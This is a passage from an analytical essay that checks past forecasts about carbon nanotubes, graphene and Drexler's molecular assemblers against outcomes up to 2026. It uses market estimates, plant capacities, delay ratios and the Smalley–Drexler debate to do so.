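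Chips need extremely pure tubes because each chip contains so many transistors. Suppose each transistor uses five tubes and a single metallic tube ruins the chip. If a fraction m of the tubes is metallic, a chip with N transistors works with probability (1 − m)^(5N).

| Share of tubes that are semiconducting | Chance that a chip with 1,000 transistors works | Metallic tubes in a chip with 1 billion transistors |
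|---|---|---|
| 67% (unsorted) | Practically zero | About 1.7 billion |
| 99% | Practically zero | 50 million |
| 99.99% | 61% | 500,000 |
| 99.9999% | 99.5% | 5,000 |

At 99.99% purity, one tube in 10,000 is metallic, which is good enough for a small demonstration. To give the billion-transistor chip the same 61% chance, only one tube in 10 billion could be metallic. A forecaster who saw the small chip work and assumed that only scaling up remained would have overlooked the need to cut the share of metallic tubes by a factor of a million.

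Engineers can keep a metallic tube from ruining a chip. In 2013 a Stanford group built a simple computer from 178 nanotube transistors after burning out the metallic tubes with a strong current. In 2019 an MIT group made a working processor with more than 14,000 transistors, using circuit designs that tolerate some metallic tubes. On the table's assumptions, 99.99% purity would leave about seven metallic tubes in a chip of that size. But phone processors in 2019 had billions of silicon transistors. Other groups have since made nanotube transistors in commercial silicon factories and purified the tubes much further. Still, no company sells a nanotube processor, and IBM's project has already taken nearly twice as long as IBM aimed for.

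Nanotube memory chips have also been slow to reach the market. In an article about a 2013 review in Science, Eileen De Guire of the American Ceramic Society listed memory devices among the things that nanotubes "today are used in". IDTechEx's *The CNT Success Story Begins* (2020) reported that Fujitsu intended to launch a nanotube memory device.

### Bayer's plant

Bayer's plastics division, Bayer MaterialScience, sold multi-walled nanotubes as Baytubes. In 2007 it doubled its pilot capacity at Laufenburg, on the German-Swiss border, to 60 tonnes a year. Martin Schmid, who ran the nanotube operations, told Chemistry World that lower prices would open up new uses, but that this was "probably not going to happen" at the prices of the day. Harry Swan, managing director of the British producer Thomas Swan, called it a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because a company ought to be sure of the market before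 it expands but sometimes has to expand to create the market.

Bayer expanded in early 2010, opening a plant in Leverkusen that could make 200 tonnes of nanotubes a year. CHEManager's *Bayer MaterialScience* (2010) described it as the largest of its kind in the world. Planning, development and construction had cost about €22 million. At the opening, Joachim Wolff, a member of Bayer MaterialScience's executive committee, cited forecasts that the nanotube market would grow by 25% a year and be worth $2 billion within ten years.

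Growth of 25% a year for ten years multiplies a market by 9.3, so the forecast of $2 billion in 2020 implies a market of about $215 million in 2010. The actual market was probably smaller than that even in 2020, as the next part shows. The plant was small relative to the forecast. Selling all 200 tonnes at $200 a kilogram would have brought in $40 million a year, or 2% of the expected market.

Chemistry World's *Company terminates Baytubes project and seeks to divest its know-how* says Bayer was anticipating demand, but that demand did not come. In May 2013, the company announced that it was giving up nanotubes (Klebaur, 2013). Patrick Thomas, the division's chief executive, remained convinced of their "huge potential". But the promising applications were either "very fragmented" or too far from the company's main products, and Thomas did not expect a mass-market use that suited Bayer in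 the foreseeable future. Reinforced Plastics' *Bayer MaterialScience shuts down carbon nanotubes project* reports that the 30 employees moved to other jobs in the group.

Prices had fallen enough by then to meet Schmid's condition. Max Lake, president of the nanofibre maker Pyrograf, had predicted in 2007 that multi-walled tubes would sell for around $60 a pound (about $130 a kilogram) over the next few years. By 2013 De Guire was quoting prices of up to about $100 a kilogram. Lake was right about the price, but cheaper tubes did not produce a mass market in plastics. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Industrial Scale Production of Carbon Nanotubes Enable Their Widespread Use?* argued that the key question was which products to put them in.

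Other producers made the same bet. According to figures De Guire took from the Science review, world capacity rose from about 200 tonnes in 2005 to 4,600 in 2011, an average of 69% a year. That was well above the market growth of about 40% a year that Chemistry World reported in 2007. IDTechEx, a British market research firm, concluded that the expansions before 2011 "proved premature". Some producers left, and total capacity stagnated for years while the remaining factories gradually used more of their capacity.

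### How big the market was in 2020

Nobody keeps an official count of nanotube sales, and published estimates for about 2020 differ by a factor of more than 100. IDTechEx put the market at under $150 million in 2019–20. MarketPublishers' *Carbon Nanotubes Market* gave $2.6 billion for 2019, which would make Bayer's forecast correct. The *Global Carbon Nanotubes Databank Market Report* gave $17.2 billion for 2020.

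Dividing each estimate by the tonnage sold gives an average price, which helps to choose between them. *LG Chem's 'Dream Material' Carbon Nanotube Yeosu Plant Starts Operation* (Kim) puts world demand in 2020 at about 5,000 tonnes. At that tonnage, the largest estimate implies an average price of about $3,400 a kilogram, the middle one $520 and the smallest no more than $30. Bulk buyers paid $200 to $300 a kilogram in 2007, and prices fell after that. Single-walled tubes raise the average, but the world used far too few of them to explain the larger estimates. IDTechEx's estimate is therefore the most believable of the three, and Bayer's forecast was too high by a factor of at least 13.

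The 5,000 tonnes also show that the industry already had nearly enough capacity in 2011 to meet demand in 2020.

### Batteries

The cathode of a lithium-ion battery is a layer of powder on a metal foil. The powder stores lithium but conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers mix in some carbon to carry electrons to and from the foil. Traditionally they used carbon black, a fine soot whose roundish particles must touch in an unbroken chain to carry current. A nanotube is a long thread that can bridge many gaps, so manufacturers need less carbon. Kim reported in 2021 that nanotubes conduct about 10% better than carbon black in this role and let manufacturers use about 30% less additive. Manufacturers fill the saved space with more of the lithium-storing powder.

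Most of the problems described above matter much less here. The tubes don't need to withstand pulling, and a length of 10 micrometres is enough to connect particles that are only micrometres across. A mixture of metallic and semiconducting tubes is also fine. The tubes still clump, so producers usually grind them into a liquid and sell a paste. Metal left over from growing the tubes can short-circuit the battery. Large customers therefore test a new supplier's product in several rounds over one to two years, according to Cnano Technology's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of a leading Chinese producer.

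Hyperion was already selling nanotubes for their conductivity in 2007, mainly for car fuel lines, where plastic must not build up static, and for plastic body panels, which have to conduct so that sprayed paint sticks evenly. Plastics Technology reported that less than 5% of nanotubes made plastic as conductive as 10 to 15% of carbon black did. A careful reader of the trade press could have picked conductivity as the right property that year, but would have needed a forecast about electric cars to find the right market. About 200,000 electric cars were sold worldwide in 2013, when Bayer gave up, and 23.6 million in 2025. IDTechEx's *Finally, the First Mass Market Adoption of a Nanocarbon* (2022) dated the first true mass market to the boom in these cars. That was 31 years after Iijima's paper, compared with the 20 years often quoted for a new material.

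LG Chem, a South Korean company, began researching nanotubes in 2011. In 2021 it opened a 1,200-tonne plant, six times the size of Bayer's, with a sister company, LG Energy Solution, lined up as a customer. In May 2023 it began building a fourth plant, intended to double its capacity to 6,100 tonnes by 2025 (LG Chem, 2023). Its existing capacity was therefore about 3,000 tonnes, the amount Bayer had once planned to reach in 2011 or 2012.

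Batteries used about 22,500 tonnes of multi-walled tubes in 2025 and only 30 tonnes of single-walled tubes, which still cost roughly 40 times as much per kilogram, according to figures from the Korean firm SNE Research in Asia Economy's *Conductive Additives for Lithium-Ion Batteries to Grow into 3 Trillion Won Market*. Nanotubes made up 22% of conductive additives by weight and 57% by value, or about $700 million. Besides LG Chem and Cnano, the main producers of multi-walled tubes include JEIO and Kumho Petrochemical in Korea and Dynanonic in China.

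Chinese figures look much larger because they usually count paste rather than the nanotubes in it. Zeng, Ruan and Yue (2026) estimated in *25年报及26年一季报点评* that Cnano, which has 51.6% of the Chinese market for multi-walled paste, shipped the equivalent of about 75,000 tonnes in 2025, 17% less than the year before. At 5% tubes by weight, that is under 4,000 tonnes of nanotubes. The company shipped another 15,500 tonnes of multi-walled paste in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huatai Securities' *Single-Walled CNT Shipments to Continue Ramping Up* (2026).

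Paste figures also cast some doubt on SNE's total. Cnano's report cites a forecast of 630,000 tonnes of paste in China in 2030, after growth of 24.3% a year. That implies about 212,000 tonnes in 2025, containing about 10,600 tonnes of nanotubes. China makes roughly three-quarters of the world's batteries, so the world total for 2025 may be closer to 14,000 tonnes than to SNE's 22,500.

### How the forecasts did

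| Forecast | Outcome by the end of 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley, April 2001: nanotubes in flat-panel displays within 5 or 10 years | No nanotube television on sale | Wrong; delay ratio above 5.1 (near end) and 2.6 (far end) |
| Lake, 2007: multi-walled tubes at about $130 a kilogram within a few years | Up to about $100 by 2013 | Right |
| Bayer, 2010: a $2 billion market within 10 years | Under $150 million in 2019–20; about $700 million for batteries in 2025 | Wrong; ratio probably above 1.7 |
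| IDTechEx, September 2020: a market of over $500 million within a decade | Battery use alone passed this by 2025 | Right, and too cautious; ratio about 0.5 or less |
| Industry forecast reported by Kim, April 2021: demand of 20,000 tonnes in 2024 | Between about 14,000 and 22,500 tonnes for batteries in 2025 | Close, perhaps a year or two late |

The forecasts from 2020 and 2021 were much more accurate than the earlier ones, but they were also easier to make. Large customers were already buying nanotubes for batteries by then, so forecasters mostly had to estimate how many batteries the world would make. It is still unclear whether the market will reach Bayer's $2 billion. MarketsandMarkets estimates the market at $1.78 billion in 2026, but IDTechEx's *Billion Dollar Carbon Nanotube Market Continues to Grow* (2025) forecasts only a little over $1.25 billion by 2035.

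Demand from battery makers confirmed the general prediction that industry would use nanotubes by the thousand tonnes, but not the predictions about cables and computer chips, which depended on different properties and mostly on a different kind of tube. Gschwend's forecast is harder to judge. Nanotubes are nowhere near as pervasive as plastic by weight, since the world makes over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, but millions of drivers now own products containing them without knowing it.

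### Single-walled tubes in 2026

Producers are now expanding capacity for single-walled tubes, which are long and flexible enough to keep the silicon particles in some battery anodes connected as they swell during charging. OCSiAl, a Luxembourg company that dominates this market, planned to double its capacity in 2026 and eventually to reach as much as 1,000 tonnes a year. SNE does not expect batteries to need that much until about 2035. But OCSiAl has large customers, including Volkswagen's battery company, according to Evertiq's *OCSiAl to supply single wall carbon nanotubes to PowerCo facility* (2026).

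Even today's demand is uncertain. Cnano reported that Chinese shipments of single-walled paste exceeded 20,000 tonnes in 2025, but Zeng and colleagues' conversion for Cnano's new plant implies that such paste is only about 0.4% nanotubes. Chinese shipments would then contain about 80 tonnes of nanotubes, compared with SNE's figure of 30 tonnes for the whole world. Huatai Securities cut its profit forecasts for Cnano in May 2026 because demand was growing more slowly than it had expected. Cnano is building its 450-tonne project in three equal phases and will decide when to build the second and third after seeing how well the first phase's output sells.

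## Graphene: a dated roadmap and market forecasts checked against results

Some people forecasting graphene's future around 2012 were more cautious because they had seen what happened to carbon nanotubes. In October 2012, Konstantin Novoselov and five co-authors published a roadmap in Nature that gave dates for particular products. Most of those dates have held up well so far, partly because they were easy to meet. Forecasts of the graphene market's size are much harder to score because analysts still disagree about how much graphene companies sell.

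### The roadmap of 2012

Novoselov wrote the roadmap, published in Nature, with Vladimir Fal'ko of Lancaster University and researchers from Texas Instruments, AstraZeneca, BASF and Samsung. Lancaster University's press notice *How the wonder material graphene could change our lives* (2012) lists the main dates, but its first sentence is much more optimistic than the roadmap. It opens with the hope that graphene could "dominate the electronic market in the near future", while the roadmap put the replacement of silicon at around 2030.

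The delay ratios in the table count from October 2012.

| Forecast of October 2012 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First graphene touch-screen devices could be on sale in 3 to 5 years | One phone by 2013, another in March 2015 | Early; ratio at most 0.4 for the first phone and 0.8 for the second, against the near end |
| Prototype of rollable electronic paper by 2015 | Flexible prototype in September 2014 | Right, if flexible counts as rollable; ratio about 0.9 against the start of 2015 |
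| Light detectors, fast wireless devices and terahertz generators (for medical and security scanners) not before 2020 | A very fast light detector in a laboratory by 2015; no large market by the end of 2026 | Right as a minimum |
| Anticancer drugs unlikely before about 2030 | Still in research in 2026 | Right so far |
| Replacement of silicon unlikely before about 2030 | No graphene processor on sale | Right so far |
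| Uses that need the lowest grade come first | Sports goods, plastics and coatings came first | Right |

According to Watts's *Engineering Alumnus Pioneers Large-area Graphene Film*, the first phone came from 2D Carbon Tech, a Chinese company that the engineer Peng Peng founded in 2011. The second was the Galapad Settler, which Graphene-Info's *Touch panel* page listed at $399. Both were ordinary flat phones, and the bendable graphene screen was still a prototype in the summer of 2015.

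The touch-screen forecast was fairly easy to get right. Researchers had made a 30-inch graphene film and a working touch panel by 2010, as Chemistry World reported, and 2D Carbon introduced its own panel in the year of the roadmap. A single product is also enough to fulfill a forecast of "first devices". The Settler's makers produced 30,000 phones, while their graphene supplier, Moxi, had built a line for 10 million 15-inch sheets a year, according to Ren (2015), a survey of Chinese producers. A 15-inch sheet covers about nine 5-inch phone screens, so at full speed the line could have supplied all 30,000 phones in about three hours. If the roadmap had predicted that a tenth of new phones would have graphene screens by 2017, it would have been badly wrong.

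The electronic paper prototype met the roadmap's date, but it should also count for less. The University of Cambridge's *First graphene-based flexible display produced* describes a bendable screen, like that of an e-reader, which the university built with the company Plastic Logic. Plastic Logic already knew how to make displays on flexible plastic, and the graphene replaced one metal layer in its existing design, so the screen would have bent without graphene.

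The dates of 2020 and 2030 are minimums, so only an early arrival could have proved them wrong. They were still useful, because a company that read them in 2012 would have known not to plan for a graphene processor that decade. As an estimate of when graphene drugs will arrive, 2030 now looks too early. A new medicine usually spends six years or more in human trials, and most work on graphene drugs has not reached that stage.

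The forecast about grades of graphene is the most impressive. Novoselov expected uses that tolerate poor graphene within a few years, while those needing the best "may well take decades". This wasn't obvious to physicists at the time. Jari Kinaret, who directed the European Union's €1 billion graphene research programme, told Courtland in *Graphene Has a Place on the Hype Cycle, Says European Flagship Director* (2015) that physicists think of electronics first because it is closest to their minds, but that the first real uses might be in composites. Graphene skis and tennis racquets were already on sale ten minutes' walk from Kinaret's office.

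### Three ways to make graphene

The low-grade uses came first because no method of making graphene produces sheets that are large, perfect and cheap.

The cheapest way to make graphene is to break up graphite. A producer can stir graphite in a liquid until the layers slide apart, which a team at Trinity College Dublin showed is possible even in a kitchen. Thomas Swan, the British nanotube producer, adopted that technique. More often, producers treat the graphite with strong oxidisers, which add oxygen to the layers and push them apart. They then remove most of the oxygen with heat or chemicals. Both methods produce powder by the tonne, but the flakes are small and uneven in thickness, and the chemical treatment leaves holes and stray oxygen that obstruct electric current.

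Thickness matters because only the outside of a flake touches the plastic around it. One gram of single-layer graphene has a surface of 2,630 square metres, counting both sides. A gram of ten-layer flakes has 263 square metres, and the layers inside can slide over one another like the inner walls of a nanotube. A powder of thick flakes therefore needs much more carbon to have the same effect on the plastic.

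Large sheets need a different method, chemical vapour deposition. Manufacturers heat copper foil in a gas that contains carbon, and the carbon settles on the metal as a film one atom thick. The film starts growing at many points at once, and the patches don't join perfectly. To use the film in a screen, manufacturers have to back it with plastic, dissolve or peel away the copper, press the film onto glass and remove the plastic. The film can tear, wrinkle or pick up dirt at any of these steps. In about 2015 Peng's company was still working to improve its yield.

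The third method is to heat a crystal of silicon carbide until silicon leaves the surface and the remaining carbon forms graphene. The graphene crystals are excellent and can stay where they grew, which suits high-frequency transistors. But silicon carbide wafers are too small and expensive to use for large areas such as television screens.

A few point defects or double-layer patches can make a graphene sheet perform orders of magnitude worse than a nearly perfect one, according to *From Production to Market* (2026), a review of 100 graphene producers. The review also found that about 69% of the production methods in use were chemical, and that single-layer graphene made up only 2.5% of the products on offer.

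### What producers sold as graphene

Many products sold as graphene were mostly graphite. In 2018 researchers at the National University of Singapore tested samples from more than 60 suppliers in America, Asia and Europe. Physics World's *The value of sorting graphene flakes from fakes* reports that most samples contained less than 10% graphene, defined as flakes of fewer than ten layers. Only one sample contained more than 40% high-quality graphene. Antonio Castro Neto, who led the study, said it was unclear whether the producers knew this.

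The study counted suppliers, not tonnes, so it doesn't show how much of the graphene sold worldwide was really graphite. Thick flakes may also be good enough for some plastics. But the result suggests that some failed trials of graphene were really trials of graphite. A company that mixed mislabelled graphite into a paint and saw no improvement would have learned little about graphene, and might not have tried again.

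Buyers still have trouble checking producers' claims about their graphene. *From Production to Market* looked at the websites of 60 producers and found that 14 published no technical measurements of their product and 32 showed no laboratory evidence for their claims. Fewer than 5% of producers worldwide had an independent certificate from the industry's main trade body.

### Why graphene makes a poor switch

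People hoped graphene would replace silicon, but it has a problem that better manufacturing can't fix. A transistor in a processor is a switch that has to turn off. In silicon, electrons can carry current only after crossing the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in the material can have, and very few cross it when the switch is off. Graphene has no band gap, so some electrons can carry current at any applied voltage.

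To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose a chip has a billion transistors and each passes a millionth of an amp when on. An ordinary graphene transistor might still pass a tenth of that when off, so a billion idle transistors would leak 100 amps. At one volt that is 100 watts, enough to make a phone too hot to hold. If each transistor passed only a hundred-thousandth of its on current when off, as silicon transistors easily can, the total leak would be 0.01 amps.

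The whole sheet behaves like the metallic tubes in a nanotube chip, so engineers can't simply remove the bad parts.

Physicists had calculated in 1947 that graphene has no band gap, long before anyone isolated it. Researchers also knew ways around the problem. Cutting the sheet into ribbons a few nanometres wide opens a gap, but rough edges then slow the electrons, and their speed was the main reason for wanting graphene. Kinaret mentioned another transistor design, in which electrons tunnel through a barrier. Such transistors switch off reasonably well but are hard to manufacture. Kinaret called the missing gap "close to being a game stopper" for ordinary digital electronics.

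Graphene's lack of a band gap doesn't matter in golf clubs, which don't need it to switch a current off. It helps in light detectors, because a material without a gap can absorb light of any colour. Kinaret's programme produced a detector that worked at 50 gigahertz, the limit of the equipment used to test it. A forecaster in 2012 could therefore have ruled out one famous use on physical grounds while leaving the others open.

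### How the old screen material kept its place

Touch screens need a coating that conducts electricity and lets light through. The existing material is indium tin oxide, which is brittle and contains an expensive metal. Peng argued that graphene film was cheaper, easier to make and flexible. But at around the same time, the industry newsletter Instrument Business Outlook summarised a report from Nature that graphene's production cost would have to fall by about half for it to replace the oxide. Sales fit the Nature report better. By the end of 2014, 2D Carbon could make 150,000 square metres of film a year, enough for roughly 20 million phone screens, but its sales for a year were just under $1 million.

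Graphene also had trouble matching the performance of indium tin oxide. A single layer lets through 97.7% of the light but usually conducts less well than a normal coating of the oxide. Stacking layers improves the conduction, but four layers let through only about 91% of the light (0.977⁴), and the maker has to transfer a film four times without tearing it. IDTechEx called the result "less-for-more", meaning that a customer would pay extra for a slightly worse screen.

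Graphene's flexibility was supposed to make up for this. But most phones are rigid, and when folding phones went on sale in 2019, their makers used other conductors, such as fine metal mesh. Only a month after the roadmap appeared, the analyst Ghaffarzadeh (2012), in *IDTechEx Forecasts a $100 Million Graphene Market in 2018*, expected graphene to have limited success in both screens and transistors. The roadmap was right about when the first screens would arrive, but Ghaffarzadeh's forecast would have been more useful to an investor.

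Sometimes an existing technology improves until it no longer needs the new material. In 2011 McKenzie, a physicist who ran an LED lighting business, attended a workshop on using graphene to carry heat away from LED bulbs, which at the time gave out more heat than light. By 2020 a bulb needed only 5 watts and produced barely 2 watts of heat, so there was little left to carry away, and better graphene wouldn't have helped.

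### Market forecasts from 2012 onwards

Ghaffarzadeh's article also gave IDTechEx's forecast of a $100 million graphene market in 2018. Two months later Lux Research, which also sells market forecasts, predicted that sales would grow from $9 million in 2012 to $126 million in 2020, as Peach (2013) reported in *Graphene sales growing at 40%, to pass $125m by 2020*. Lux said this fourteenfold rise was less than some of the hype implied. Its lead author, Ross Kozarsky, cited "the rocky history of carbon nanotubes" as a reason for caution. Lux expected flakes to outsell films, and they have.

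By November 2018, when graphene sales were due to reach $100 million, IDTechEx instead expected them to reach almost that much by 2021, according to Mertens (2018), in *IDTechEx*. By the company's own estimate, growth forecast to take about six years would take nine, a delay ratio of about 1.5. This is a modest error for a market that barely existed when the forecast was made.

Whether IDTechEx's first forecast came true on time depends on whose sales figures one uses. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany collected 103 market reports published between 2013 and 2022. The estimates for 2022 averaged $380 million but ranged from $50 million to $1.1 billion, according to Graphene Flagship's *Global graphene market will continue to grow, researchers find* (2024). If the market was $380 million in 2022 and had been growing by 30% a year, it was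 about $133 million in 2018, and the forecast came true on time. If the market was only $50 million in 2022, the forecast had still not come true and its ratio was already above 1.6.

McKenzie wrote that graphene applications could be worth $5.5 billion by 2027, a figure that also comes from the Fraunhofer study. It is the top of the study's range, which starts at $0.34 billion and has a central figure of $1.5 billion. McKenzie also put the 2022 market at about $100 million, growing 20 to 30% a year, though the Flagship's account gives that $100 million for graphene in batteries alone. At 30% a year, $100 million would grow to about $370 million by 2027, and reaching $5.5 billion would take growth of more than 120% a year. Anyone can check a market forecast this way in a minute, and doing so would have caught the mistake.

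### Disagreement about 2026 itself

Market forecasts can be hard to score even once the year they cover arrives. In the autumn of 2026, two firms published estimates for that year, two weeks apart, and one was 69% higher than the other. The table compares them with three older sets of figures, extended to 2026 using the growth rates published with them.

| Source | Graphene market in 2026 | How the figure arises |
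|---|---|---|
| IDTechEx, reported by Mertens in 2018 | About $245 million | On the path from almost $100 million in 2021 to almost $350 million in 2028 |
| *From Production to Market* | About $525 million | $195.7 million in 2023, growing 39% a year |
| Wissen Research's *Graphene Market Set to Reach US$ 3.94 Billion by 2031* (2026) | $970 million | Estimate of October 2026 |
| Factmr's *Graphene Market to Reach USD 7.95 Billion by 2036* (2026) | $1.64 billion | Estimate of November 2026 |
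| Market report quoted by RISE, a Swedish research institute | About $2 billion | $1.32 billion in 2024, growing 22.5% a year |

The largest figure is about eight times the smallest. Estimates of past sales also disagree, and for 2023 the review and the report that RISE quotes differ more than fivefold.

The two firms agree more closely about 2031 than about the current year. At Factmr's growth rate, the market would reach about $3.6 billion in 2031, within 10% of Wissen's $3.94 billion. The firms are unlikely to know 2031 sales better than current ones. Their forecasts may agree because buyers of such reports expect to see a figure of several billion dollars within five or ten years.

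Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each firm counts. The Flagship's article suggests that some reports include finished products that contain graphene and others leave them out. If a $200 tennis racquet contains one gram of graphene powder that costs $100 a kilogram, an analyst who counts the powder adds ten cents to the market, and one who counts the racquet adds $200. Estimates for graphene composites in 2022 ran from under $20 million to almost $12 billion, and the upper figure is more than ten times the highest estimate for the whole graphene market that year.

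For nanotubes, dividing the market estimates by the tonnage gave average prices that exposed the implausible estimates, but this method doesn't work well for graphene. *From Production to Market* puts world production at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year. At 25,000 tonnes, Wissen's estimate implies an average price of $39 a kilogram and Factmr's $66, and either is believable for a mixture of cheap powders. But the market also includes far more expensive laboratory-grade material, and the review found that prices for the same type of graphene could differ by more than $100,000 per 100 grams. A small error in estimating how much laboratory-grade material people buy would therefore change the total market value a lot.

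A forecast such as "a $1.5 billion market in 2027" has an event and a date, but it cannot be checked because it doesn't specify which publisher's figure will settle it or what that publisher counts. The IDTechEx forecast of 2012 can be scored only because IDTechEx kept publishing its own figures.

### Products and volumes in late 2026

Tonnage estimates are uncertain too. PreScouter's *Graphene Manufacturing in 2022* (2022) estimated that producers could make about 800 tonnes a year in 2020, less than the 909 tonnes that Instrument Business Outlook had given for 2015. Going from 800 tonnes to more than 20,000 in six years would require over 70% growth a year. PreScouter more likely missed much of the Chinese industry, since it placed most producers in Canada, Australia and the UK, while a few Chinese companies now account for close to 70% of world output. Ren's survey also listed some Chinese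 capacity as slurry, which is mostly liquid, so graphene tonnages may have the same problem as those for nanotube paste.

If 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes is right, graphene compares well with at least one forecast. The Fraunhofer researchers derived a median demand of 30,000 tonnes for 2028, within a range of 9,000 to 170,000. Individual plants can still be tiny, though. Graphene Manufacturing Group's *GMG Reaches Major Commercial Milestone with On-Time Startup* (2026) announced an Australian plant that the company expects to make 10 tonnes a year once it is running properly.

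The products on sale are mostly ordinary goods with a little graphene in them. *Graphene's commercial moment could be here* (Daftari, 2026) lists plastic parts for Club Car golf carts, in production since October 2025, and the soles of sports shoes. The British company Concretene used a graphene additive in 60 concrete railway sleepers, saving 3.75 kg of cement in each. Graphene did get into mass-market phones, as a heat-spreading film that Huawei introduced in 2018 rather than as part of the screen. Paragraf, a spin-out from the University of Cambridge, makes magnetic-field sensors from higher-quality graphene.

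On the six-stage ladder, graphene powder has reached repeatable production and products on sale, though its quality is uneven. Even Factmr's figure of $1.64 billion for the graphene market is about a tenth of the market for carbon black, which graphene competes with in many plastics. Cost is still a large part of the problem, because makers of concrete and plastics work on thin margins and can pay only a little extra. Graphene producers can't cut their costs much without either selling more or making worse graphene.

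Demand for batteries revived the market for nanotubes and could do the same for graphene. Volexion, a Chicago company, coats battery cathode powder with graphene and reports up to twice the battery life in its own tests. Battery makers are still checking the coating, and Volexion plans to install a pilot production line in 2027.

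## Molecular nanotechnology: expert dates for a machine that was never built

Most of the dates that experts gave between 1986 and 2005 for Drexler's assembler have passed, and nobody has built one. But in 2026 a company in Ottawa reported that it could perform the basic operation an assembler would need. It used mechanical force to place carbon atoms on a surface, in patterns of up to 18 atoms.

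### Placing molecules and copying machines

A chemist usually dissolves molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and gets the right product by choosing molecules that react readily in only one way. Drexler proposed a method called mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule on its tip and presses it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there.

One arm would be too slow to make anything useful by itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and an arm that placed a million of them a second would need 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers to build more assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his 1986 estimate that an assembler with its own simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms. Drexler allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms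 a second, a billion-atom assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

If an assembler and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, their number would double each time and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. A single assembler making every copy itself would produce only 36. If the 69 billion were mostly carbon, together they would weigh only about a milligram. After less than six more hours of doubling, they would weigh a kilogram.

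Copying was also supposed to make goods cheap. The first assembler might cost billions to develop, but later ones would cost little more than their raw materials and energy, and so would anything they made. In a 2006 letter printed with the reissue of his book, Drexler put the raw materials at a dollar a kilogram. At that price a square metre of solar-electric sheet would cost about one cent, and a laptop about ten cents. These prices assume machines that seldom break, make few mistakes and need almost no attention. Nobody has been able to test these assumptions.

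By then Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had replaced the free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory, in which fixed arms and conveyors join small parts into larger ones. A part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so a 10-kilogram factory might make 10 kilograms of goods within hours. Drexler now considered tiny self-copying machines needlessly complex, but a factory could still build another factory, so the argument about cost still applied. Neither design exists, so a forecast can be scored without knowing which one the forecaster had in mind.

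### The dispute with Smalley

Smalley, the nanotube chemist, attacked the idea in Scientific American in 2001, and Drexler answered with an open letter. In December 2003, Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). The exchange contains a fairly clear argument with four premises, some of which held up better than others, though people often describe it as a draw or a shouting match.

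Smalley first argued that an assembler would need many fingers, because it must control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to release an atom. Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are bonded together, so an arm that positions the molecule positions all of them, and ribosomes build proteins without fingers. Drexler clearly won this point. Smalley mostly stopped defending his argument and asked what the assembler would use instead of fingers.

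Smalley continued that if the assembler used something like an enzyme, it would need water, because enzymes work only in water, and so it could never make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them. Smalley had overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other solvents. But Drexler's examples were weak too, because those processes make material in bulk and don't place individual atoms in chosen positions.

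The most important premise was that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Drexler had argued in his second letter that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the position, the molecules or the neighbouring atoms, or choose something different to build. He cited calculations indicating that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer. In the closing letter, Smalley compared the method to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and thought that the list of reactions that would work reliably could only be "a very, very short list". Almost no experiments addressed the question in 2003, so neither man could show how many reactions would work reliably.

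Smalley also asked how the machine would notice its own errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler called this systems engineering and pointed to conveyors, computers and spare capacity, as in an ordinary factory. That is a reasonable answer to whether such a machine could exist, but it implies that building one would take a great deal of work. Drexler wrote that uncoordinated science projects would never add up to a factory.

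### The dates

The earliest dated forecast, in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, was that assemblers would sweep the world within ten to fifty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing the book in *Technology Review* (1986), agreed that it would take less than fifty years. After that, people in the field were reluctant to give dates. According to a retrospective by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he gave about the clearest timeline of the institute's first decade in 1994. He said that anyone counting on the benefits should plan on 20 years, to be conservative, and anyone worried about a rival getting there first should plan on 10.

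Both figures can come from the same belief, for example that the machine will probably arrive in 10 to 20 years. Drexler would seem much more optimistic to someone who heard only the 10 than to someone who heard only the 20. When an expert gives a date, it helps to know whether the expert was trying to avoid a date that was too early or one that was too late.

In 1995 Wired magazine asked five experts when a molecular assembler would arrive, and they answered 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2025. Nobody has built one yet, so the table gives the minimum delay ratio for each forecast, counting whole years to 2026. The ratios will keep rising until somebody builds one.

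| Forecast | Date given | Minimum delay ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | 10 to 50 years | 4.0 (near end), 0.8 (far end) |
| Drexler, 1992 | 15 years "would not be surprising" | 2.3 |
| Drexler, 1994, for planning | 10 or 20 years | 3.2 or 1.6 |
| Wired poll, 1995 | 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015, 2025 | 6.2, 3.1, 2.1, 1.6, 1.0 |
| Freitas and Merkle, 2004 | 10 to 20 years "plausible" | 2.2 (near end), 1.1 (far end) |
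| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist, 2005 | 2025 | 1.05 |

The far end of Drexler's original window, 2036, is the only date in the table that hasn't passed. Freitas and Merkle also reported that most estimates in 2004 ran from one to four decades, so some of those are still open as well. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, also expected nanotechnology early, which critics have since held against his AI forecasts.)

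Despite his Nobel-winning expertise in carbon chemistry, Smalley gave 2000, the earliest and worst of the five dates in the Wired poll. Six years after the poll, he was the best-known sceptic. The poll doesn't show what each expert meant by "assembler", and Smalley may have had something less ambitious in mind than Drexler did. He may also have changed his mind. In his 2003 letter he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology.

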